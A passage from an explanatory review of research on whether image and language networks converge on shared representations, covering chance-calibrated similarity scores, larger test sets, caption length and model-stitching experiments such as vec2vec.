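Later measurements with the same kind of data put the score in context. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) reports 0.135 for one pair of models on the same 1,024 images and captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) reports a peak of 0.143 between an image model and a text model, but about 0.5 between two image models or two text models. Since even models that learn from the same kind of data fall far short of a perfect score, it is an unrealistic standard. But the match between images and text is much weaker than the match within either type, so "shared representation" overstates what the experiment found. The evidence for convergence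 comes mainly from the upward trend in the scores rather than their level.

### Limits that the researchers named

Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because images and text do not carry the same information. The word "apple" doesn't specify whether the apple is red or green, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from a reviewer of the paper. Huh and colleagues suggest a more careful version of the hypothesis, in which two models can match only to the extent that their inputs share information and both models have the capacity to represent it. They ran a preliminary test of this by varying the length of the captions.

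The study also had little evidence outside vision and language. According to the paper, robotics did not yet have a standard way to represent the state of the world, as there is for images and text. Robots are also expensive and slow, which limits the amount and variety of training data. Convergence might appear in robotics once the data improve, but the paper gives no direct evidence either way.

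Specialised systems are a more serious exception, because more data might not make them converge. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may need few of the same concepts. A shortcut that ignores most of reality can even be more efficient for a narrow task. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that must perform well on many tasks. Wentworth's convergence claim covers learners of many designs, so it would need either a similar restriction or an account of which concepts a specialist can do without.

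"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also acknowledges that AI researchers may be producing some of the convergence. Many researchers set out to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the chips they already have. These choices could make networks more alike, and more like people, even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

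## How much of the similarity survives better measurement?

Huh and colleagues compared image and text networks using one score, neighbour overlap, and one set of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. In 2026 several groups repeated the comparison with other scores, larger test sets and corrections for chance. They all found some similarity, but they disagree about what kind it is and whether it still grows as networks become more capable.

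### Correcting for chance

Large networks can score higher on similarity measures than small ones even when they are no more alike. Gröger and colleagues gave two reasons for this in February 2026.

One is width, the number of neurons in a layer. If the vectors are long and the test set is small, some patterns in one network will line up with patterns in the other by accident, and CKA counts them as similarity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA of two networks, A and B, when the n inputs are randomly mismatched:

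average chance CKA = √(p_A · p_B) / (n − 1)

Here p is roughly the number of directions in which a network's vectors vary. With 1,024 inputs, two networks would score about 0.05 by chance if p were 50 for each, and about 0.29 if p were 300. The chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually keep the highest score over all pairs, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance alone.

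Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores to remove both effects:

1. Pair every picture with its own caption and find the highest score over all pairs of layers. Call it s.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture gets a random one, and find the highest score again. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

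For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. A perfect score stays at 1. When the researchers tested this on unrelated random data, raw CKA scores rose with width and depth, but the calibrated scores stayed at about zero.

They then applied it to 204 pairs of models (12 language models and 17 vision transformers), using the same pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45. A score based on Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of vectors fits another after the best possible rotation, fell similarly, from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. (Huh and colleagues had described the CKA trend as very weak. A correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how steeply, so the two descriptions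 may be compatible.)

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs, and it showed no similarity after calibration. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one because identical distances guarantee identical neighbours, but not the reverse.

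Calibration weakened the CKA trend but did not eliminate it, since the correlation of 0.45 is still positive. Gröger and colleagues say they report whether there is evidence of convergence above chance and do not prove that it is present or absent.

### Enlarging the test set

Koepke and colleagues argued in April that 1,024 items are too few to test for detailed agreement. If only a dozen of the pictures show cars, both networks will pick mostly cars as the neighbours of a car, whatever finer distinctions each makes. With millions of pictures, the image network may pick a car in the same pose while the text network picks a caption that names the same model, so their choices don't overlap even though both are sensible.

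To test this, the researchers kept the original 1,024 items as queries and added up to 15 million more pictures and captions to the pool searched for neighbours. At k = 10, the overlap between an image model and a text model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. At k = 1, which counts only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

Overlap fell much less between models that process the same kind of data. At k = 1, two language models kept an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 as the set grew to a million items, and two image models kept 0.35 to 0.45. The models in each pair were different sizes of the same family, which favours a high overlap. Koepke and colleagues also paired two image models from different families, and their overlap was lower but still far more stable than the overlap between images and text. Over the same range, no pair of models that process the same kind of data lost more than about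 half of its overlap, while the image–text overlap fell about fiftyfold.

An overlap of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times what chance would produce for ten neighbours among 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that this is not the issue, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

The overlap did not fall when k grew in proportion to the test set. It was about as high with a million items and k = 10,000 as with 1,024 items and k = 10. In both cases, the neighbourhood is broad, at about 1% of the items. The trend with capability also depended on k. Among a million items, it disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues therefore dispute the word "local" in Gröger and colleagues' conclusion. They think that the ten nearest of 1,024 items mostly reflect broad categories, so the similarity that survived calibration was coarse.

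Shi and colleagues repeated this kind of test in October with sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. At k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest. Going by the slopes they report, each doubling of the test set removed about a third of the overlap for pairs of a vision model and a language model, and about 14% for pairs of vision models. It removed almost nothing for copies of one language model that differed only in their random starting weights. For unrelated networks, each doubling would halve the overlap.

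Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale, because an item's k nearest neighbors lie closer to it in a larger set. The low score on 15 million items therefore doesn't contradict the higher score on 1,024, since the two scores measure agreement at different levels of detail. But the change of scale isn't enough to defend the claim that image and text networks agree in detail, because their overlap fell much faster than the overlap between two vision models.

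### When one picture has many captions

The Wikipedia test set gives each picture one caption, but in the larger Wikipedia collection that Koepke and colleagues drew from, 24.6% of the images have more than one caption and 7.1% of the captions belong to more than one image.

The researchers tested the effect on a dataset with 12 computer-generated images for each text and 11 generated captions for each real picture. The overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images for each text, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions for each picture.

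We can learn little about the networks from this fall in overlap, because it would happen even if neither network had changed how it arranges the world. An image's nearest neighbours are now other images made from the same text, but the text network has only one copy of that text, so its nearest neighbours have to be different texts.

Koepke and colleagues confirmed this with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. RSA ranks every pair of inputs by distance within each network, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means that both networks rank the pairs in the same order, as in the invented example of the cat, dog and lorry. As the researchers added images for each text, RSA stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 and CKA between 0.63 and 0.66. They therefore attribute the fall in overlap to a limitation of the overlap score and don't treat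 it as evidence against convergence.

### Coarse and fine structure

Koepke and colleagues studied what image and text networks do share using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as breeds of dog. They had an AI model write detailed captions for the photographs and used the agreement between two vision models as a standard. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of that standard when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA.

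The two scores differ because CKA depends mainly on the few directions in which the vectors vary most, while RSA gives every pair of inputs the same weight. Koepke and colleagues showed this by cutting both representations down to their main directions of variation. For one vision model and one language model, RSA peaked at about 0.75 when they kept only three directions and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. The same procedure lowered RSA by only 0.02 for two vision models and by 0.003 for two language models.

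Vision models order the fine detail in one consistent way and language models in another. The minor directions are therefore not just noise, because if they were, models of the same kind would disagree about them too.

In November, Herbst and colleagues found a less extreme version of the same pattern using neighbour overlap. About 100 dimensions captured most of the match between images and text, although the language models' vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120 entries. Ordering most pairs by distance presumably takes fewer dimensions than finding the ten nearest of 1,024 items.

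The ImageNet classes provide a more direct test of whether networks share coarse but not fine structure, and the result is less clear-cut. When Koepke and colleagues averaged each class into a single point, leaving only differences between classes, RSA between vision and language models was 0.79. The least similar pair of vision models scored 0.94, so the image–text match reached 84% of that level. Within classes, where only fine differences remain, it reached 77–85% of the vision models' level. On this measure, the shortfall is about as large between classes as within them. The evidence that networks share only coarse structure therefore comes more from the larger test sets and the three main directions. An account in terms of natural latents would have to explain both the agreement and its limits.

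### Do longer captions close the gap?

Part of the gap may exist because captions leave things out. Huh and colleagues varied the length of captions and found that more detailed ones gave a closer match, but they left open how much the missing information matters.

Koepke and colleagues went much further, with AI-written captions that ranged from a single sentence of fewer than 15 words to descriptions of over 1,000 words. For the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, longer captions raised RSA between vision and language models from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, but captions of about 250 words already gave nearly all of the gain. RSA between language models given the same captions was much higher, at 0.92 to 0.99 for every length. Detailed captions also did not prevent the collapse on larger test sets. When the researchers gave a million pictures new captions averaging 478 words, overlap at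 a fixed k was higher at every set size but still fell as the set grew.

In both experiments, more detailed captions increased the similarity, but the longer captions showed that the gains stop well short of a full match. Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information, not from what information they have. That is plausible but not certain, because these experiments average a language model's vectors over all the words of a caption, and a single average may lose much of what a 500-word description contains. Two language models could still match each other closely, because both would lose it in the same way.

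The original Wikipedia captions gave lower similarity scores than AI-written captions of any length. Gröger and colleagues used the original captions, so their scores probably understate how similar the networks are.

### Do newer language models still follow the trend?

Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would match vision models more closely as they improved. To check this, Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original pictures and captions. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a line relating a model's benchmark result to its overlap with the vision model DINOv2, using 19 of the models from the 2024 study. They then used these lines to predict the overlap of 36 newer models.

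The predictions were scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the new models' average every time. A negative value means the line did worse than that. On two tests of basic language ability, HellaSwag and Wikitext, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, it ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. Newer models that did better on these four tests did not match DINOv2 more closely.

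The extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot does not seem to cause this. When Koepke and colleagues separated models with and without such training, R² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks. Calibrated CKA and RSA also gave negative values. But on three of the four reasoning and knowledge tests, the line had fitted even the original models only loosely, so it was never very reliable for prediction.

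Herbst and colleagues reached a more favourable result in November by changing the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, and measured capability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation between capability and overlap was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. It was 0.66 on DOCCI, a dataset with long, careful captions written by people, and calibration did not change it. The correlation was still 0.59 after an AI model shortened the captions to a tenth of their length, which suggests that their quality matters more than their length.

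These findings can both be right. A correlation across models from weak to strong can be positive even if the strongest have stopped improving, and Koepke and colleagues were asking about the strongest models. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items with k = 10, so the trend they found is in coarse agreement. Neither group found a trend among newer models on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning depends less on the knowledge that pictures and text share.

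Neither study settles what happens when vision and language models both improve. Koepke and colleagues saw the levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they did not test newer and better vision models alongside the newer language models.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that the February comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in being local rather than global, and also in ignoring exact distances. If overlap survives calibration and CKA does not, either difference could be the reason.

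You et al. therefore looked for a global score that ignores distances. A network's minimum spanning tree is the set of 1,023 links that connects all 1,024 items, directly or through other items, with the least total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

In the previous section's invented example of six inputs, the image network's tree links cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–sledge, sledge–car and car–lorry. The text network's tree has the same links except that cat–car replaces sledge–car. The networks share four of five links, so their score is 0.8.

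Each of the 204 pairs of models that Gröger et al. had used shared more links than expected by chance, and stronger models generally shared more. You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the overall structure.

They then made both scores sensitive to distance by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight:

weight = exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / τ)

d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, corrected for overall scale, and τ sets how strict the test is. This τ is not the threshold used in calibration. A link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

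| Strictness | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test must give lower scores, which explains some of this fall. The trend with capability also flattened for both scores as the test became stricter, and this is more informative than the fall itself. You et al. found the same pattern with another distance measure and with models of video and text. Their results support the February finding that networks match more closely on which items are related than on how far apart those items are.

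The claim about global structure is weaker. The tree scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues explain that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they studied, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the tree score is mostly another measure of local agreement. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this match grows with model size.

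The two networks differ in the order of their distances as well as the sizes. Shi and colleagues fitted the best order-preserving curve between the distances in the two networks, and it explained hardly more than a straight line did. If one network had only stretched long distances more than the other, keeping all pairs in the same order, the curve would have fitted closely.

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) argues that the disagreement between vision and language models comes from the data and will persist however large the models become. In one example, two captions about small birds on branches had a similarity of 0.97, while the two photographs had a similarity of −0.06. Across a large set of captioned photographs, the similarities in a vision model and a language model differed on average about three times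 as much as those in two models of the same kind.

This factor of three is less reliable than it looks, because the same-kind models were close relatives, such as two sizes of DINOv3. When the researchers compared DINOv3 with CLIP's image encoder, the difference was 10.9 times the baseline, more than three times the gap between DINOv3 and the language model. Their measure compares raw similarity values, which can evidently differ widely between two vision models. The individual examples are more convincing. Pictures and captions emphasise different things, and it is hard to see why larger models would stop reflecting this difference.

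### Is there still a case for global convergence?

Part of the dispute comes from comparing scores that make different demands. Shi and colleagues arrange the demands by strength, so that two networks that meet one of them exactly also meet every demand below it:

1. All distances are equal.
2. All distances are equal after rescaling, which guarantees a perfect CKA score.
3. All pairs of inputs come in the same order of distance, as a perfect RSA score requires.
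4. Each input ranks all the other inputs in the same order.
5. Each input has the same k nearest neighbours, as a perfect neighbour overlap requires.

Matching spanning trees follow from the third demand but not from the fourth. Huh and colleagues' idealised learners would meet the first demand, while most of their evidence concerns the fifth. This gap is a fair criticism of the original argument. It also means that one pair of networks can pass a weak test and fail a strong one without any contradiction. (Shi and colleagues also prove which demands separately trained networks will meet in two simple models of learning.)

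Their more surprising claim is that calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. They followed four families of language models from small to large, recorded the highest CKA over all layers, and computed the rank correlation between this score and model size:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
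| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

An invented example shows how a trend can reverse. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large model has a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are about 0.38 and 0.31, so the large model now scores lower. This reversal would be correct if the threshold measured how much of the raw score was due to chance. But Shi and colleagues found that the threshold is set by the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the ones that produced the best real match.

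They therefore also calibrated CKA at fixed layers, halfway through the network and at the end. The trend at these layers kept its direction in all four families, so they consider global convergence an open question.

Their evidence is not strong enough to reinstate it either. Two of the families have only three sizes of model, too few for a statistically significant trend. When the researchers calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score, the LLaMA-1 trend still reversed, although they had predicted that it would not. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before scoring. Without clipping, the mid-layer BLOOMZ trend fell from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Because the BLOOMZ trends change direction with a routine processing step, they are poor evidence for any version of the hypothesis.

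The evidence for global similarity is much stronger among language models alone. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they found the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, then compared how the directions were arranged in different models. They used a version of CKA that corrects for chance. The average score between families was 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Ordinary activations scored 0.76. So a global match can survive correction for chance when the models learn from the same kind of data. Within families, the score rose with model size up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then levelled off.

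### Where the dispute stands

| Question | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do image and text networks match better than chance? | Agreed | The match survives calibration in the work of Gröger and colleagues, You and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues. |
| Do networks match more closely when they learn from the same kind of data? | Agreed | Koepke and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues found a large difference. |
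| Do image and text networks agree more on neighbours than on distances? | Largely agreed | Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues found this with different methods. |
| Do image and text networks share fine detail? | Mostly not, on present evidence | Overlap at a fixed k collapses on large test sets. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to the change of scale. |
| Do better language models still match vision models more closely? | Disputed | Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off on reasoning tests. Herbst and colleagues found a trend on knowledge tests when captions are informative. |
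| Why does a gap remain when captions are detailed? | Disputed | Koepke and colleagues blame how networks organise information. Gideoni and colleagues blame differences between pictures and text. |
| Does the overall geometry of image and text networks converge with size? | Open | The answer depends on the choice of layers, the calibration and the processing of the vectors. |
| Would improving vision and language models together close the gap? | Open | Koepke and colleagues leave this to future work. |

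## Can parts of one network work inside another?

The scores in the last two sections compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. They don't show whether one network could make any use of the other's arrangement. Model stitching tests this more directly, with a hybrid of one trained network's early layers (the sender) and another's later layers (the receiver):

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
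2. Choose where to cut. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Insert a small new layer between the two halves and train only this layer, usually on the receiver's own task, such as naming the object in a photograph.
4. Measure the hybrid's error on new inputs and subtract the error of the intact receiver. The difference is the stitching penalty.

As a formula, for a sender A, a receiver B and a cut at layer ℓ:

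penalty = min over s in S of L(B>ℓ ∘ s ∘ A≤ℓ) − L(B)

L is the error, A≤ℓ is the sender up to the cut, B>ℓ is the receiver after the cut, and S is the set of connecting layers the experimenter allows.

The two invented networks described earlier differ by a rotation. In the first, the cat is at (1, 0) and the dog is at (0.8, 0.6). In the second, the cat is at (0, 1) and the dog is at (−0.6, 0.8). A connecting layer that turns (x, y) into (−y, x) converts the first arrangement into the second exactly, so the penalty is zero.

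### Why the connecting layer must be weak

The test needs a connecting layer because the neurons of two networks don't correspond. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined two image classifiers with no trained layer between them, and the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of photographs.

A powerful connecting layer would spoil the test in the opposite way, because it could learn the task itself and the hybrid would do well whatever the sender contributed. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, demonstrated a similar problem by retraining all of the receiver's layers after the cut. After that much retraining, the result could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

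They therefore allowed only linear connecting layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. In an image network, their layer also uses the same weights at every position and can't combine information from different positions. As a check, they stitched in an untrained sender with random weights. The penalty was high, especially for late cuts, so the connecting layer could not make up for the sender's lack of training.

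### Are all good networks alike?

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers to test whether two networks capture the same visual information. They started with AlexNet, an early deep image classifier that misclassified 43% of ImageNet photographs on its own. They then replaced its early layers with those of each of three other networks, one trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places, and one on both.

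| Cut after layer | Error with ImageNet sender | Error with places sender | Error with sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first two layers are almost interchangeable between networks, whatever data the network supplying them was trained on. By the fifth layer, those from the network trained on places are a poor substitute, though the combined network still does far better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic image codes and later ones are more specific to the task.

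Bansal and colleagues used stitching to decide between two accounts of what training produces. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each network performs well in its own way, and the networks' parts are incompatible. Successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations in the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike.

Most of the results favoured the Anna Karenina view, that successful networks learn similar representations. When two networks of the same design started from different random weights, the early layers of one could replace those of the other at any cut, and accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points. It fell by at most 5 points when the early layers came from a network trained without labels and the later layers from one trained on labelled photographs. In one such pair, CKA, a measure of similarity between representations,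 ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but accuracy never fell by more than 3 points.

The two measures can disagree because stitching ignores whatever the task doesn't need. If someone appends 1,000 random numbers to every vector in a network, CKA will fall, but a connecting layer can discard the extra numbers. The drawback is that a stitching result always depends on a particular task.

Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score can't do. Bansal and colleagues trained one network on 25,000 pictures and another on 10,000. The second network improved when its early layers were replaced with those of the first. Layers from wider networks also improved narrower ones, but not the other way round. In a network trained only to tell animals from objects, the first half of the layers worked as well as those from a network trained on all ten classes,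 but the later layers did not.

These results are good evidence for a fairly narrow version of the Anna Karenina idea. All the experiments used image classifiers, and the two halves of each hybrid usually had the same or a similar design.

### Stitching through shared landmarks

If two networks really differ by little more than a rotation, nobody should need to train a connecting layer at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, tested this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of anchors, which are inputs that both networks have processed:

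r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), sim(x, a₂), …, sim(x, aₖ))

In the invented example, the anchors are the cat and the dog, and a wolf is at (0.6, 0.8) in the first network and (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. In both networks, the wolf's similarity is 0.6 to the cat and 0.96 to the dog, so its relative representation is (0.6, 0.96). If sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, uniform rescaling doesn't change these numbers either.

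Moschella and colleagues trained the later half of a system to work from such lists, then connected it to different first halves without further training. In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell positive product reviews from negative ones in English. They then connected it to language models for Spanish, French and Japanese, using translated reviews as anchors. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 83, 78 and 66, compared with 90 for English. With ordinary vectors in place of the lists, its scores for the three other languages were between 44 and 54.

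On ImageNet the cost was much larger. Hybrids of four pretrained image networks scored between 31 and 62, while the same classifiers scored 73 to 82 with the senders they had trained with. The method assumes that the angles between vectors are the same in both networks, and these losses suggest that the assumption is only roughly true. (Ordinary vectors did far worse, scoring below 0.1 in the two ImageNet hybrids where the researchers could try them.)

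An experiment on individual words found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement. It compared the relative representations of about 20,000 English words in two separately trained collections of word vectors. The closest match to a word from one collection was usually the same word in the other. But in a combined list of each word's ten nearest neighbours from the two collections, only 34–39% of the words were neighbours in both.

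### From pictures to words

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected image networks to a language model that had learned only from text. They froze the image networks and the language model, trained one linear layer between them on captioned photographs, and had the language model continue the phrase "A picture of".

The three main senders were trained with different amounts of language. CLIP was trained on full captions, a ResNet on category labels, and BEIT on filling in hidden parts of pictures, without any words. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the resulting caption named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with the ResNet, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with an untrained network.

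When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, they usually named a similar one, and on average its mistakes were about as close to the truth as those of the other two models. Merullo and colleagues concluded that BEIT passes on coarse visual properties, such as habitat or flippers, but not exact categories. Simple classifiers trained directly on BEIT's vectors also did less well, so at least part of the shortfall lies in what BEIT had learned, not in the connection to the language model.

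This bears on Wentworth's sub-claim that the natural summaries are the ones people use. Further training on labelled photographs raised BEIT's score on one captioning test from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. BEIT seems to have learned the categories that people have words for largely from people's labels. However, a single 2021 network first trained without text is weak evidence, and newer ones may separate such categories better.

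### Translating without a dictionary

All these experiments use matched examples: labelled photographs, captions, or anchors that both networks have processed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that doesn't need them. It works with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Vec2vec takes a million vectors from one model and a million from another, made from entirely different passages, and learns to translate between the two.

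This is possible in principle for the same reason that one can align two unlabelled maps of the same country. If the pattern of dots is distinctive enough, there is only one good way to lay one map over the other. Vec2vec sends the vectors of both models into a shared space and out again, and training pushes it towards four goals:

- A second network, which tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail.
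- A vector sent into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged.
- Pairs of vectors should be as similar after translation as before.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated a vector and looked for its nearest neighbour among 8,192 real vectors from the target model. Across 20 translations between five models, the nearest neighbour came from the same passage 82–100% of the time. Six of these results are unimpressive because they involve three models built on the same base model, BERT, whose vectors already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. For the other 14, vectors almost never matched without translation, but vec2vec still matched them 82–100% of the time.

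The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The share of correct matches is a better measure, because vectors in some models are all fairly similar to one another. For one pair of models, vec2vec reached an average similarity of 0.83, but so did a rival method that almost never found the right passage.

The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, and they performed worse on other text. One of them found the right passage 84% of the time on that kind of text but only 1% of the time on medical records, although its average cosine similarity hardly changed. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

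A simpler successor suggests what vec2vec had been exploiting. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the competing networks with a few geometric steps:

1. Sort each model's vectors into clusters and compute the centre of each cluster.
2. Make a table of the similarities between centres for each model, and find the pairing of centres that makes the two tables agree best.
3. Use the paired centres as anchors, as in Moschella's method, and match each vector with the average of its closest counterparts in the other model.
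4. Find the rotation that best carries the vectors onto their matches, then repeat the matching and fitting to improve it.

The final map is linear and close to a rotation. Dar reports that it matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 examples instead of 2 million, on an ordinary processor. Since a rotation preserves every distance, distances as well as neighbours must be fairly similar across text-embedding models, as Murphy and Brostow's comparison of language models also suggested. Neither Dar's method nor vec2vec shows that this holds between images and text. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective.

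### When a stitch works for the wrong reason

Doubts about ordinary stitching began when Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found, in *Model Stitching*, that they could feed a late layer of one small image network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the connecting layer had found a representation that gave the right answers but differed from the one the receiver normally works with. Balogh and Jelasity supported this suspicion in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), which found that a connecting layer trained only to get the task right can produce vectors quite unlike anything the receiver normally processes. When similarity is measured by the accuracy of such stitching, a layer can even score as less similar to itself than to some other layer.

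Smith, Mannering and Marcu tested this doubt in a controlled experiment in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025). They trained a receiver network to recognise greyscale handwritten digits and a sender network to recognise plain patches of colour. They then assigned each colour to a digit (for example, red to 0 and green to 1) and trained a connecting layer on the colour patches. The hybrid was right 100% of the time, wherever they joined the two networks, while the intact receiver scored 99% on its own digits. By the usual standard the two networks are perfectly compatible, although they had learned to recognise unrelated features.

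Smith and colleagues then replaced the sending network with artificial data. They made ten random vectors, one for each digit, and scattered data points around them. These points also stitched perfectly into a digit recogniser. The team next tried larger receivers, including one that identifies birds from recordings of their songs. They fed this receiver photographs of ten kinds of object through an ImageNet network.

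| Cut before | Photographs into birdsong network | Random clusters into ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 15% | 5% |
| Block 2 | 19% | 4% |
| Block 3 | 25% | 97% |
| Block 4 | 46% | 100% |
| Block 5 | 76% | 100% |
| Final layer | 88% | 100% |
| Intact receiver on its own task | 78% | 76% |

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's vectors form well-separated clusters. A linear layer can send ten clusters to almost any ten places if their centres point in independent directions, so training only has to find ten places that the receiver classifies as the required answers. Accuracy fell when the researchers added noise to blur the clusters. The untrained-network control can't rule out this explanation, because random weights are unlikely to sort inputs into clean clusters.

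Several of these experiments arguably depart from the original procedure, because the connecting layer learns a task that the receiver never learned. But Smith and colleagues also ran a version that follows the procedure, using coloured digits whose colour and shape always indicate the same answer. A sender that relied on colour still appeared fully compatible with a receiver that relied on shape. The table also shows that stitching can fail, since photographs hardly worked in the early layers of the birdsong network.

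In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) accept the objection and propose a repair. They start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. The two images may look nothing alike to a person or another network. They train the connecting layer on these artificial images, using the intact receiver's responses to them as the target, and then test the hybrid on ordinary photographs. This training works only if both networks rely on the same cues, because otherwise the receiver will respond differently to the artificial image and the photograph, and the connecting layer will learn the wrong mapping.

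Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on pictures containing a pixel whose colour gave away the class. Ordinary stitching produced high similarity scores, in the later layers, between this sender and a receiver trained on normal pictures. With the new procedure, the similarity quickly fell to chance. Two networks trained on normal pictures kept more of their similarity, though it was lower than with ordinary stitching. So stitching can detect a difference in cues if the experimenter designs it to. The researchers tested only image classifiers, and they point out that there is no independent standard of true similarity for checking the new measure.

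Stitching and similarity scores are related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that the match between two networks' tables of similarities can set a limit on the error of a stitched model. A good match therefore implies a workable stitch, but the reverse need not be true.

### Moving activations between language models

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, August 2026) tests whether one language model can use another's activations while it is writing. It compares four small models. Three of them, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right. The fourth, FLAN-T5, has an encoder in which each word's representation also depends on the words after it.

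The first test used a small trained network to convert the source model's activations for a question into the target model's format. A conversion succeeded if the resulting vector was closer to the target's own vector for that question than to its vectors for 19 others. In three pairings of decoder-only models, 45–50% of conversions succeeded, compared with 5% expected by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the success rate was 5%, the same as chance.

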